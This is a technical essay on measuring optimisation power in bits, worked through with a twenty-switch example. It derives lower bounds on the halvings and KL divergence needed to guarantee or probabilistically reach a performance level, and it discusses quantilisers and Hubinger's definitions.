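# Optimisation power measured in bits: halving a space of policies, and what that guarantees about performance

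## The measure and a worked example

Optimisation power measures, in bits, how hard it would be to match a result by luck. A result that a random attempt would match or beat half the time is worth one bit, one that it would match or beat a quarter of the time is worth two, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The literature often uses "optimiser" loosely to mean anything that pushes the world towards some outcomes rather than others, such as a chess program or natural selection.

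Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed the measure in 2008. It can compare very different processes on one scale because the calculation ignores how the optimiser works inside. It needs only a ranking of the possible results from worse to better and the probability of each result without an optimiser.

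An optimiser that has cut its options in half twenty times has applied twenty bits of optimisation. How good its result is depends on which options it cut, so twenty bits alone don't guarantee the very good result one would expect.

### Yudkowsky's definition

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as its example. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do would serve a driver less well than the Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. Some designs are faster or safer, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements are at least as good as the Corolla. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the designers' optimisation by how small that fraction is.

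*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines optimisation power more fully. The calculation starts by ranking all possible outcomes by preference. It then divides the number that rank at least as high as the outcome the optimiser achieved, including that outcome itself, by the total number of outcomes. If there are infinitely many outcomes, or some are likelier than others, it adds up a measure over them instead of counting. The resulting share is the probability that a random pick would do at least as well. Optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share.

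The base-2 logarithm of N, written log₂ N, is the number of times one must double 1 to reach N. So log₂ 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. The best has a share of 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. The second best has a share of 2/8, because two outcomes are at least as good, so it scores 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, gives this example. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, since all eight are at least as good. A one-in-a-million target comes to 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20. The logarithm is convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply while their bits add. Hitting a 1-in-8 target (3 bits) and, separately, a 1-in-4 target (2 bits) amounts to hitting a 1-in-32 target (5 bits).

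The calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are in value. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect to repair, because the first case intuitively involves more optimisation. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, accepts it because he wants a measure that also covers things with no preferences, such as a probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater. Order is all that matters for a question about reaching a fixed standard, but it is clearly not enough for one about average performance.

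Yudkowsky's smallest example is a single switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position counts as one bit of optimisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, one bit of entropy has to go somewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. On this view, an optimiser moves disorder from things it cares about to things it doesn't.

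Yudkowsky wanted the number partly for prediction. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program cannot foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win, and he wanted a way to say how far up the ranking a powerful mind should be expected to push the world. The number also measures surprise, meaning how improbable such a good result would be without an optimiser. He concluded that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimising process.

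That last step needs more care than he gave it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the strength of the evidence for an optimiser also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the measure itself, since the bits still correctly describe how unlikely it is to do this well without an optimiser.

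The measure also requires knowing the ranking. An observer who chooses the preference after seeing the result can always find one that makes the result look extraordinary. Yudkowsky gave the example of thirty coin flips that yield a random-looking string, which would be worth 30 bits if a mind had wanted exactly that string. He proposed a compression test, in which a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of future observations by more than the length of the claim itself. The problem does not arise when the ranking is fixed in advance, as it is in everything that follows.

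Yudkowsky distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he proposed to measure as optimisation power divided by the resources used. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he wrote that the definition closest to his idea came from the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who tied intelligence to quickly finding a good-enough answer in a search space that looks immense beforehand. He did not expect anyone to compute exact optimisation powers for most real problems. He intended the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as exact Bayesian updating is for reasoning under uncertainty.

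The measure so far scores outcomes, and a good outcome may be largely due to luck. In both posts Yudkowsky therefore extended the measure to plans. A plan can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities, so comparing plans can require weighing a small chance of something excellent against a large chance of something decent. A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this. It takes a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. One can then measure the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the plan the optimiser chose. This share depends on the observer's probabilities. If the optimiser knows the world better than the observer does, the observer will underrate its plans, and the main sign of this is that they turn out better on average than she expected.

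### From plans to policies and halvings

The version for plans is the useful one for asking what an optimiser can guarantee, and it needs some notation.

A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The *reference distribution*, p, gives the probabilities with which policies would be drawn if nothing were optimising. The *performance* of a policy a is its score, U(a), and the *performance level*, t, is the score that it must reach. All policies that score at least t together form the *target set*, G. The *required bits* for level t are then

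b(t) = −log₂ p(G),

where p(G) is the total probability that p gives to the policies in the target set. The minus sign replaces the reciprocal in Yudkowsky's recipe, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Raising t can only remove policies from G, so b(t) never falls as the standard rises.

Evan Hubinger put Yudkowsky's definition into much this form at the end of 2020. MIRI (2021), where he worked, reported in its January newsletter that he was using optimisation power to define whether AI systems are compatible with the "strategy-stealing assumption". Compatibility, as he meant it, requires a training procedure to be about equally good at producing systems for every goal that people might give it, and he needed a unit in which to compare easy goals with hard ones. He took a space of actions with a probability measure p over it and a utility function U. The optimisation power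 of a particular action a* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total probability of all actions a with U(a) ≥ U(a*). In the present notation that is b(U(a*)), the required bits for the score that a* in fact reaches. (For a whole model, as opposed to a single action, he preferred a definition by way of quantilisers, choosers that draw at random from the best fraction of policies.)

Hubinger also interprets the bits as the number of times one has to halve the space to reach an action as good as a*. Altair describes the same thing in percentiles. A state at the 50th percentile of the ranking has one bit, and a state at the 75th has two. By the same rule, a state at the 87.5th percentile has three.

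Each cut halves the total probability of the remaining policies under the reference distribution p. If p gives half of its weight to one policy and spreads the other half over a million others, then ruling out that one policy is a full halving, although a million policies remain. With a different p, the same cut might amount to almost zero bits, so a number of bits is meaningful only for a specified reference distribution.

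Recruitment gives an everyday example. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) measures selection in "bits of search", where k bits narrow the pool to one candidate in 2^k. A test that half the population passes provides one bit. Finding someone in the top 1/32 for writing takes 5 bits, and finding a one-in-a-million specialist takes about 20. Testing all of the roughly ten billion people in the world provides about 34 bits by Wentworth's count (2^33 is 8.6 billion), and no employer can select for more than that.

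Bits from separate tests add up only when the tests are independent. If skill in mathematics and skill in writing were unrelated, a quarter of people would be above the median in both, and passing both tests would amount to two bits. Wentworth notes that the skills are correlated, so more than a quarter of people pass both, and the pair amounts to somewhat less than two bits. Similarly, when any optimiser narrows its options in stages, a second test adds a full bit only if it removes half of the probability that the first one left.

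### Twenty switches

A board has 20 two-way switches, each with one correct position, and the score is the number of switches in the correct position. A policy here is one setting of all 20 switches, since there is only one situation to act in. The reference distribution makes all 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings equally likely, so p(G) is the number of settings that score at least t, divided by 1,048,576.

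A setting scores at least 18 if no more than two of its 20 switches are wrong. One setting has none wrong, 20 have one wrong, and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 have two wrong. That makes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 of the 1,048,576 settings, or about one in 4,970, and log₂(1,048,576 / 211) is 12.28. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Score of at least t | Settings in the target set G | Share of all settings, p(G) | Required bits, b(t) |
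|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 616,666 | 58.8% | 0.77 |
| 15 | 21,700 | 2.07% | 5.59 |
| 17 | 1,351 | 0.129% | 9.60 |
| 18 | 211 | 0.0201% | 12.28 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000095% | 20 |

The first row shows what a fraction of a bit means. To score 10 or better, someone has to discard only about 41% of the settings, which is less than one halving.

A perfect score requires 20 bits, one for each correct switch, but lower scores require less than one bit per correct switch. A score of 18 requires 12.28 bits because 211 settings have at most two wrong switches, while only one has none. Altair makes the same observation about coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Three heads in three flips earn 3 bits, but two heads earn only 1, because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads.

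The number of bits needed to gain one more point rises with the score. Going from 10 correct switches to 11 takes about half a bit, going from 17 to 18 takes 2.7 bits, and going from 19 to 20 takes 4.4. Near the middle of the range, many settings meet the standard, and raising it by a point excludes a fairly small share of them. Near the top, each extra point excludes most of the settings that are left.

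### The result and the narrowing

The word "bits" does two jobs in this literature, and the switches help to keep them apart.

In Yudkowsky's definition, and in Hubinger's formula for a single action, bits measure a result already achieved. A board at 18 scores 12.28 bits however it got there. Wentworth's bits of search describe the narrowing of options before the final choice, as when a recruiter has ruled out some candidates but not yet hired anyone. In this second sense, the *survivor set* S is the set of policies that an optimiser has not ruled out. After k *halvings*, S has probability 2^-k under p, so k = −log₂ p(S), which need not be a whole number.

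Suppose an optimiser learns the correct positions of ten of the twenty switches, fixes them, and leaves the other ten to chance. The survivor set contains 2^10 = 1,024 settings, one in 1,024 of the total, so the optimiser has made exactly ten halvings. The final score can be anything from 10 to 20 and averages 15. A score of 15 counts as 5.59 bits. A score of 18 counts as 12.28 bits, which is more than the ten halvings because the optimiser was lucky with the remaining switches. It scores 18 or better in 56 of the 1,024 cases, or 5.5%. This figure is the optimiser's *success probability*, s, for the level t = 18, which is the chance that the policy it finally chooses lies in the target set.

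*Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers a way to take the luck out of the result score by averaging it over everything an action might lead to. Averaged over all 1,024 survivors, the ten-switch optimiser's score is about 6.0 bits, still far from ten. The optimiser halved the space ten times, but it did not discard only the lowest-scoring settings. It also discarded many with 17 or 18 correct switches, because at least one of their errors was among the ten switches it fixed.

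A board can also score bits without any optimisation. Setting every switch by coin flip involves no halvings, yet the resulting board scores about 1.2 bits on average. Altair noticed that this happens in general, because a random state has an even chance of ranking above the median and so gets about one bit. He was not sure what to make of this and suggested using the difference in bits between two states. For example, moving a board from 15 to 18 is worth about 6.7 bits wherever one places the zero. Using differences removes the credit for a lucky starting board, but not for lucky changes after that.

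In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, another reader illustrated the ambiguity with an eight-state puzzle and a machine that always leaves it in the best state. One run earns 3 bits. If the machine solves the puzzle again, the bits add up to 6, but it would be strange to say that the machine has become twice as powerful. The reader suggested that the total measures the pressure exerted, and that dividing it by the number of runs gives the machine's own power, 3 bits. This works for a machine that never fails. If a machine succeeds only some of the time, a few runs are weak evidence of its long-run success rate, which is what we want to know. Yudkowsky also told a commenter that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes and was not trying to capture how much work a search takes.

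A guarantee depends on the narrowing, because it has to hold before anyone sees the result. The number of halvings and the score of the result agree in one simple case. If an optimiser discards every setting that scores below 18 and nothing else, the survivor set is the target set of 211 settings. Then k = b(18) = 12.28, and whichever setting the optimiser draws will score at least 18.

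## Why a guaranteed performance level needs a minimum number of halvings

An optimiser that discards every setting scoring below 18 makes 12.28 halvings, and any setting it then draws scores at least 18. A short proof shows that no optimiser can guarantee this score with fewer halvings, however it chooses which settings to discard.

### The lower bound

Suppose an optimiser has finished narrowing its options and may end up with any policy in its survivor set S. It can guarantee performance level t only if every one of these policies scores at least t. The target set G contains all the policies that score at least t, so S lies entirely inside G. A set is never more probable than a larger set that contains it, so p(S) ≤ p(G). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the inequality round:

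k = −log₂ p(S) ≥ −log₂ p(G) = b(t).

Guaranteeing performance t therefore takes at least b(t) halvings. An optimiser that halves the set of switch settings twelve times has 256 left. Only 211 settings score 18 or better, so at least 45 of the 256 score lower, and the optimiser needs a thirteenth halving to guarantee 18.

The bound also limits what a given number of halvings can guarantee. Ten halvings leave 1,024 settings. These may all score at least 17, because 1,351 settings do, but they cannot all score at least 18, so the best possible guarantee from ten halvings is 17.

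Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this argument in words in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They were studying trained AI systems that run their own search, and they hypothesised that consistently reaching a given performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation power. In their account, the halvings leave a set of policies that the optimiser cannot tell apart. A guaranteed performance level has to hold for every policy in that set, which takes a minimum number of halvings. They did not say how large this minimum is, but given a reference distribution it is b(t).

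A footnote in their paper extends the argument to average performance. This is right, but the minimum is slightly lower, because some survivors may fall short if others make up for them. The largest set of settings that averages 18 has 233 members, which takes 12.14 halvings instead of 12.28. (A lower bound in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, is also in bits, but theirs measure how much information about a designer's preferences an AI's objective must contain to be safe.)

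The number of bits needed to guarantee a given performance depends on the problem and the reference distribution, not on the optimiser. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) pointed out that a problem's specification determines how a solution's value relates to its percentile, although finding that relation may require solving the problem completely. In the commenter's example, all solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to guarantee 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. For the switches, we can write down the relation because we can count the settings. For most real problems nobody can, so we may know that a minimum number of bits exists without knowing what it is.

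In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that constructing the right default distribution p is basically the entire problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The lower bound holds for every choice of p, provided that both sides of the inequality use the same one, because whether S lies inside G does not depend on p.

The numbers change if each switch would be in the correct position nine times out of ten without any optimisation. About two-thirds of boards would then score at least 18, so b(18) would fall from 12.28 to 0.56. Fixing ten switches correctly would count as 1.52 halvings instead of ten.

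### What is true by definition

A similar-sounding claim about results is true by definition. If we use bits to score an outcome that has already happened, as in *Measuring Optimization Power*, then "reaching 18 takes at least 12.28 bits" is true even for a board that someone set by flipping coins.

The lower bound applies to the stage before that, when the final policy is still open. It shows that an optimiser that has made only ten halvings cannot be certain to reach 18. The proof uses only the fact that a part is no more probable than the whole. The result depends mainly on the premise that the optimiser might end up with any of the surviving policies. If it could still pick out the better ones, it would not have finished narrowing, and k would be larger.

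A discussion of neural networks shows how easy it is to confuse the two claims. Hubinger and colleagues also posted the relevant chapter on a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), where a reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Someone replied that one could take the share of all possible parameter settings whose loss is at least as low as the loss training reached, and convert that share to bits.

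By its own admission, the reply is loose about the size of a continuous space, which has infinite volume. One could repair this by taking p to be the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters. Even then, the answer would only score a result, by giving the bits required for the loss that this training run happened to reach. To know what the procedure guaranteed, one would also need to know which other networks it could have produced, for instance from different random starting points, and how bad the worst of them would have been.

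### Allowing for failure

Few optimisers can be certain of anything, so a useful bound has to allow for some chance of failure. Suppose the optimiser draws its final policy from S according to p, so that the survivors keep their relative probabilities. Its success probability is then the share of S that lies in the target set. Writing S ∩ G for the survivors that score at least t, we have

s = p(S ∩ G) / p(S) ≤ p(G) / p(S) = 2^(k − b(t)).

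The inequality holds because S ∩ G is contained in G. If k is larger than b(t), the right-hand side is above 1 and places no limit on s. If k is smaller, each missing bit halves the best possible success probability. With no halvings, the limit is p(G), the probability of reaching t by chance.

Ten halvings are 2.28 bits too few to guarantee a score of 18 or better, so the probability of reaching that score is at most 211/1,024, or 20.6%. An optimiser achieves this maximum if its 1,024 remaining settings include all 211 that score at least 18. The optimiser that learns ten switches and leaves the rest to chance reaches only 5.5%, because it has discarded 155 of those 211 settings.

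Rearranged, the formula gives the number of halvings for a chosen success probability:

k ≥ b(t) − log₂(1/s).

Accepting a small risk of failure hardly lowers the requirement. Scoring 18 or better with certainty takes at least 12.28 halvings, while a 99% chance takes at least 12.26 and a 90% chance at least 12.13. Even settling for a 50% chance saves only one halving. The savings become large only when success is rare, with a one-in-a-thousand chance taking about 2.3 halvings.

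The result depends on how the optimiser draws from S. Suppose it fixes ten switches correctly and then sets each of the others correctly with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. It scores 18 or better 93% of the time, far above the 20.6% limit for ten halvings. This doesn't contradict the proof, because favouring the better survivors is also optimisation, and counting only the ten fixed switches leaves it out.

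A more general version covers such cases. If an optimiser makes no policy more than 2^k times as likely as it is under p, then it cannot make the target set more than 2^k times as likely either, and s is again at most 2^(k − b(t)). The optimiser with the 0.9 switches makes the perfect setting about 2^18.5 times as likely as chance does, so its k in this sense is 18.5 and it is well within the limit. (Capping the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of this ratio, gives a different bound.)

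Quantilisers meet such a cap by design. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantiliser that draws from the best fraction q of policies makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it is under p. With q = 2^-k, this is the condition above. Because the quantiliser keeps the best policies, it also has the highest success probability that k halvings allow.

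### Enough halvings in the wrong place

An optimiser can meet the lower bound on halvings for level t, or far exceed it, and still guarantee much less than t. Three ways of narrowing the switch settings show how much the guarantee depends on which settings the optimiser discards.

| What the optimiser does | Settings left | Halvings, k | Lowest score | Highest score | Chance of 18 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
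| Keeps the best 1,351 settings | 1,351 | 9.60 | 17 | 20 | 15.6% |
| Fixes ten switches correctly | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.5% |
| Fixes ten switches wrongly | 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Fixing ten of the twenty switches correctly guarantees a score of only 10, because one of the 1,024 remaining settings has the other ten all wrong. A guarantee of 10 requires only 0.77 halvings, so more than nine of this optimiser's ten halvings add nothing to its guarantee, though its average score rises from 10 to 15. Keeping the best 1,351 settings instead takes slightly fewer halvings and guarantees 17.

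An optimiser that fixes ten switches wrongly narrows the space exactly as much as one that fixes them correctly. Each leaves one setting in 1,024, so the number of halvings cannot distinguish them. But when the ten switches are fixed wrongly, the worst remaining setting scores 0 and the best scores only 10, which is the average score of a random setting.

More halvings do not necessarily improve performance. Someone who sets every switch to "up" without knowing anything about the board has narrowed 1,048,576 settings to one, which is 20 halvings, but scores only as many points as there are switches that happen to be correct in that position. Even a tiny amount of narrowing can rule out a high score. An optimiser that discards just the 211 best settings has made about 0.0003 of a halving, because almost every setting remains. However much it narrows the rest, it cannot score 18 or more unless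 it brings back discarded settings.

If an optimiser discards from the bottom, so that no discarded policy scores higher than any survivor, then b(t) halvings are enough. After at least b(t) halvings, S cannot be more probable than G. If some survivor with positive probability scored below t, every discarded policy would also score below t. S would then contain all of G as well as that survivor, which would make it more probable than G. So every survivor with positive probability must score at least t.

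To discard from the bottom, an optimiser has to know which policies fall below the cut. The formula assumes it already knows this and doesn't count the work of finding out. An optimiser with only partial knowledge, such as the positions of ten switches, needs more than b(t) halvings for the same guarantee. Each switch it knows adds one point to the guarantee but uses a full halving, so it needs 17 halvings to guarantee 17 points, whereas the best possible optimiser needs 9.60.

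### Several requirements at once

Many tasks have more than one standard to meet. If the target sets for m requirements are G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ, a guarantee of all of them needs every survivor to lie in every set. The survivor set must fit inside their intersection, which contains the policies that meet all the requirements together, and the same proof gives

k ≥ −log₂ p(G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₘ).

If the requirements are independent under p, the bits they require add up. Suppose at least nine of the first ten switches must be correct, and at least nine of the last ten. Each half of the board has 11 acceptable settings out of 1,024, so each half requires 6.54 bits and both together require 13.08. Requiring at least 18 correct overall takes only 12.28 bits, because it also allows both errors to fall in the same half.

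When two requirements tend to be met together, meeting both takes fewer bits than the sum of what each takes alone. Suppose the board must score at least 18 in total (12.28 bits) and must also have at least nine of the first ten switches correct (6.54 bits). Of the 211 settings that score at least 18, only 45 fail the second requirement, because both of their errors are in the first half. The other 166 meet both requirements, so the two together take 12.62 bits, compared with a sum of 18.82. The second requirement therefore adds only about a third of a bit to the first.

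This method extends to any number of requirements by counting the full bits for the first and, for each later one, only the bits it adds among the policies that meet all the earlier ones. In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth applies a similar argument to recruitment. He expects the share of people who pass every test to fall exponentially as the number of tests grows, even though skills are correlated, unless the correlation increases rapidly with each added skill. This is consistent with the formula, in which the total stays small only if later requirements add almost nothing. If every new requirement adds at least a tenth of a bit, for example, a hundred requirements add at least ten bits and leave at most one candidate in a thousand.

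Wentworth also mentions that an employer can sometimes make do with someone who has most of the skills. On the board, tolerating two errors lowers the requirement from 20 bits to 12.28.

If a guarantee has to hold in every environment, the surviving policies must lie in the intersection of the environments' target sets, where each target set contains the policies that score at least t in that environment. Adding an environment can only shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged, so the required bits never fall, though they sometimes stay the same. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), a paper on whether policies that perform well must work like agents on the inside, gives the example of mazes without loops. The rule "stay against the left wall" solves every such maze, so it lies in all the target sets. However many mazes there are, the required bits can therefore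 never exceed −log₂ of the probability that p gives to this rule.

Environments can also conflict. Suppose one setting of the twenty switches must score at least 18 on two boards, and the boards have different correct positions for four of the switches. The setting must match one board on two of these switches and the other board on the remaining two, and get the other sixteen right. Only six of the 2^20 settings do this, so the requirement is 17.42 bits. If the boards differ on five switches, no setting works for both.

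If the policy can tell the boards apart, it can use a different setting for each. A policy is now a pair of settings, and if p makes all pairs equally likely, the two requirements are independent and need 24.56 bits together. A hundred such boards need 1,228. This is close to a toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use to explain why training might produce systems that search for themselves. They imagine N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation power in total. It spends f(x) of them on producing a system that can apply x bits of its own to whatever instance it meets, and it spreads the rest over all N instances. Each instance then gets

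(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, while x stays as it is. With a hundred boards, a system that can work out ten bits by itself on each board needs only 2.28 more per board from training, or 228 bits in total, plus whatever it cost to make the system capable of this. Yudkowsky described a similar division of labour in 2008. For the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, optimisation was a one-time cost, but Deep Blue itself had to optimise each game separately.

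Besides using the lower bound, Hubinger and colleagues assume that training chooses x to maximise the minimum level of performance, and they equate this with maximising the bits applied to each instance. More bits do raise that minimum if the optimiser discards the worst policies first, but they don't improve performance if it fixes switches wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and its main point, that work done in advance has to be spread across all the instances, doesn't depend on this step.

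One reader of the forum version objected that real tasks do not necessarily require completely distinct policies. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. The objection is fair, but similar solutions do not by themselves reduce the required bits. Suppose the hundred boards all have the same correct positions. If p still draws a separate setting for each board, reaching 18 on all of them still takes 1,228 bits. The number falls only if p gives more probability to policies that do the same thing on every board, and it falls to 12.28 if p contains only such policies. Whether a training process can exploit what its tasks have in common therefore depends on which policies it tends to produce, as well as on the tasks.

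It also matters whether a standard applies to each environment or to all of them combined. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a procedure that runs every policy in every environment, gives each policy one number for its overall performance, and discards the policies that fall below a threshold. It suggests that the most natural choice for this number is expected utility, an average weighted by how probable each environment is. A policy can pass this test and still fail badly in a rare environment. Requiring a minimum score in each environment would exclude that policy, but would usually take more bits.

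### Target sets with probability zero

If p(G) is zero, then b(t) is infinite, so no finite number of halvings can guarantee t. After any finite number k of halvings, a policy drawn from S according to p also has zero probability of reaching t, because 2^k p(G) is zero.

This can happen when no policy scores high enough, as with a score of 21 on twenty switches. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the calculation changes when some desirable situations are impossible. It doesn't change for the levels that remain reachable, because impossible outcomes have probability zero and add nothing to p(G). But anyone who counts outcomes instead of adding up their probabilities has to leave out the impossible ones. Including them overstates the number of ways to match or beat a result, so the result gets too few bits.

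A target set that contains policies can still have probability zero if p leaves those policies out. The agent-structure project limits the length of its policies to exclude giant look-up tables, which list a response to every possible sequence of observations. But a ten-line program can do only so much, so a tight limit can exclude every policy that performs well. The project therefore keeps the limit high enough to admit at least one policy that is an agent. It found a similar problem with the performance threshold. Only finitely many scores are possible over a fixed period, so raising the threshold far enough empties the target set. The project solved this by measuring how far each policy falls short of ideal performance, which gives the standard a natural end point.

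In continuous spaces, a third kind of case arises, in which no finite number of halvings guarantees the best result. A comment under Altair's draft introduction to optimization considers the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, with lower numbers ranked as better. Every result gets a finite number of bits except 0, which gets infinitely many. The commenter accepts this because hitting exactly 0 by chance would be infinitely surprising. Repeated halving never isolates 0, since k halvings leave an interval of length 2^-k. In practice one can allow a margin, and getting within a millionth of 0 takes only 19.9 bits.

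An optimiser that finds the exact answer by algebra, without any halving, leaves a survivor set of one point. That set has probability zero, so k is infinite. The lower bound still holds, but it no longer usefully measures how much narrowing the answer needed.

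## How much average performance a number of bits can buy

An optimiser that cannot guarantee a high score may still do well on average. Fixing ten of the twenty switches correctly guarantees only 10 points but averages 15. The highest average possible with a given number of bits depends on how performance varies across policies and on whether the bits count halvings or measure KL divergence, which is an average and counts rare successes less heavily.

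### The best use of a given number of halvings

A quantiliser wastes none of its halvings, so no optimiser can get a higher average from the same number of them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) constructs a quantiliser by ranking the policies by score and finding the threshold above which their total probability under p is at most q. Each policy above the threshold gets probability p(a)/q, and each policy below it gets zero. Policies exactly at the threshold get the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantiliser draws from p, and as q shrinks towards zero it picks the best policy to which p gives any probability.

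Several policies often tie at the threshold. Carey ranks them in an arbitrary order, so only some are included. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to p, which makes the definition unique. Both versions give the same average score because tied policies score equally.

On the board, a quantiliser with ten halvings keeps 1,024 settings: all 211 that score 18 or better, and 813 that score 17. Its average is 17.23, the highest possible for any optimiser that makes no setting more than 1,024 times as likely as it would be by chance. If such an optimiser sometimes chose a setting that scores 16, some setting that scores 17 or more would still be below its probability limit, and moving probability to that setting would raise the average.

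The first halving can raise the average the most. Keeping the best half of the settings raises it from 10 to 11.76, whereas fixing one switch raises it only to 10.5. Five halvings allow an average of 14.90, and fifteen allow 18.69. Going from fifteen to twenty adds only 1.31 points.

### Hubinger's measure of a whole model

Hubinger used quantilisers to extend his measure from a single action to a whole model. If a q-quantiliser performs as well on average as the model, the model's optimisation power is log₂(1/q) bits.

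His definition takes the *smallest* fraction q for which the quantiliser does at least as well as the model, but he must have meant the largest. Reducing q removes the worst remaining policies, so it never lowers the average. If a quantiliser with q = 1% matches the model, so does every quantiliser with a smaller q, and there is no smallest q. The largest q that still matches the model gives the fewest bits needed to match it.

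This correction also removes a difficulty that Hubinger mentions in a footnote, which is that the fraction may be undefined if U is flat past some point, for example if all actions in the top 0.1% perform equally well. If the definition uses the smallest matching fraction, a model that always picks one of these actions has no definite number of bits, because every q below 0.1% matches it. If it uses the largest, q is 0.1% and the model gets 9.97 bits. Hubinger also proposed to rule out flat regions by requiring that a smaller fraction always perform strictly better, but the corrected definition doesn't need this condition. Flatness still limits the measure to at most 9.97 bits in this example, which seems right for a measure of performance because no action performs better than those in the top 0.1%.

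The optimiser that fixes ten switches correctly shows how the measure works. There are 21,700 settings that score at least 15, and they average 15.36, which is slightly too good. Adding 7,780 of the 38,760 settings that score 14 brings the average down to exactly 15. The matching quantiliser therefore keeps 29,480 settings, or 2.8% of the total, and

log₂(1,048,576 / 29,480) = 5.15 bits.

The optimiser halved the space of policies ten times, but the best use of 5.15 halvings would have produced the same average performance. By this measure, it wasted almost half of its halvings.

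An optimiser that fixes ten switches wrongly averages 5 points. Even the quantiliser with q = 1 does better, averaging 10, so this optimiser gets zero bits despite its ten halvings. The measure cannot go below zero, so a harmful optimiser gets the same score as one that does nothing. No quantiliser matches a model that outperforms every policy to which p gives positive probability.

### KL divergence as a count of bits

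The count of halvings assumes that an optimiser rules some policies out and keeps the others in their original proportions. Many optimisers instead make good policies likelier without ruling anything out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far such an optimiser has moved away from the reference distribution. If π(a) is the probability that the optimiser chooses policy a, then

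KL = Σ π(a) log₂(π(a) / p(a)),

where the sum runs over all policies. For each policy, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimiser has made it. One then averages these logarithms, weighting each policy by how often the optimiser chooses it. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. Most papers use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

If an optimiser draws from the survivor set according to p, the KL divergence equals the number of halvings, k. Each survivor is 2^k times as likely as before, so every logarithm in the average is k.

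The measure matters in practice because developers often train language models to maximise a reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a small divergence is desirable because it implies the model largely keeps its original capabilities.

KL divergence is never negative. *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a set of lecture notes from McGill University, proves this using the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. Applying this fact to the ratios p(a)/π(a) shows that minus the KL divergence is at most log 1, which is zero.

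That fact leads to a lower bound on the KL divergence needed to reach level t with probability s. Divide the policies into the target set G and everything else. The total KL divergence is the divergence between the two-way splits, plus the average divergence within the two groups. The second part cannot be negative, so

KL ≥ s log₂(s / p(G)) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s) / (1 − p(G))).

The term −s log₂ p(G) is s·b(t). The terms that contain only s add up to −h(s), where

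h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability s. It is one bit at s = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The one remaining term, −(1 − s) log₂(1 − p(G)), is never negative, and dropping it gives

KL ≥ s·b(t) − h(s).

With s = 1 this becomes KL ≥ b(t), so a guarantee takes as many bits of KL divergence as it takes halvings. As s falls below 1, the bound on KL divergence quickly drops below the number of halvings. A perfect board has b(20) = 20. To reach it half the time, an optimiser that draws from a survivor set needs 19 halvings, but the bound on KL divergence is only 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 bits.

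An optimiser can come extremely close to this bound by tossing a coin. On heads it sets all twenty switches correctly, and on tails it picks a setting at random. This makes the perfect setting about 2^19 times as likely as under p, and every other setting half as likely. The logarithm is therefore about 19 on heads and almost always −1 on tails. Heads contributes about 9.5 bits to the average and tails subtracts about 0.5, for a total of about 9 bits.

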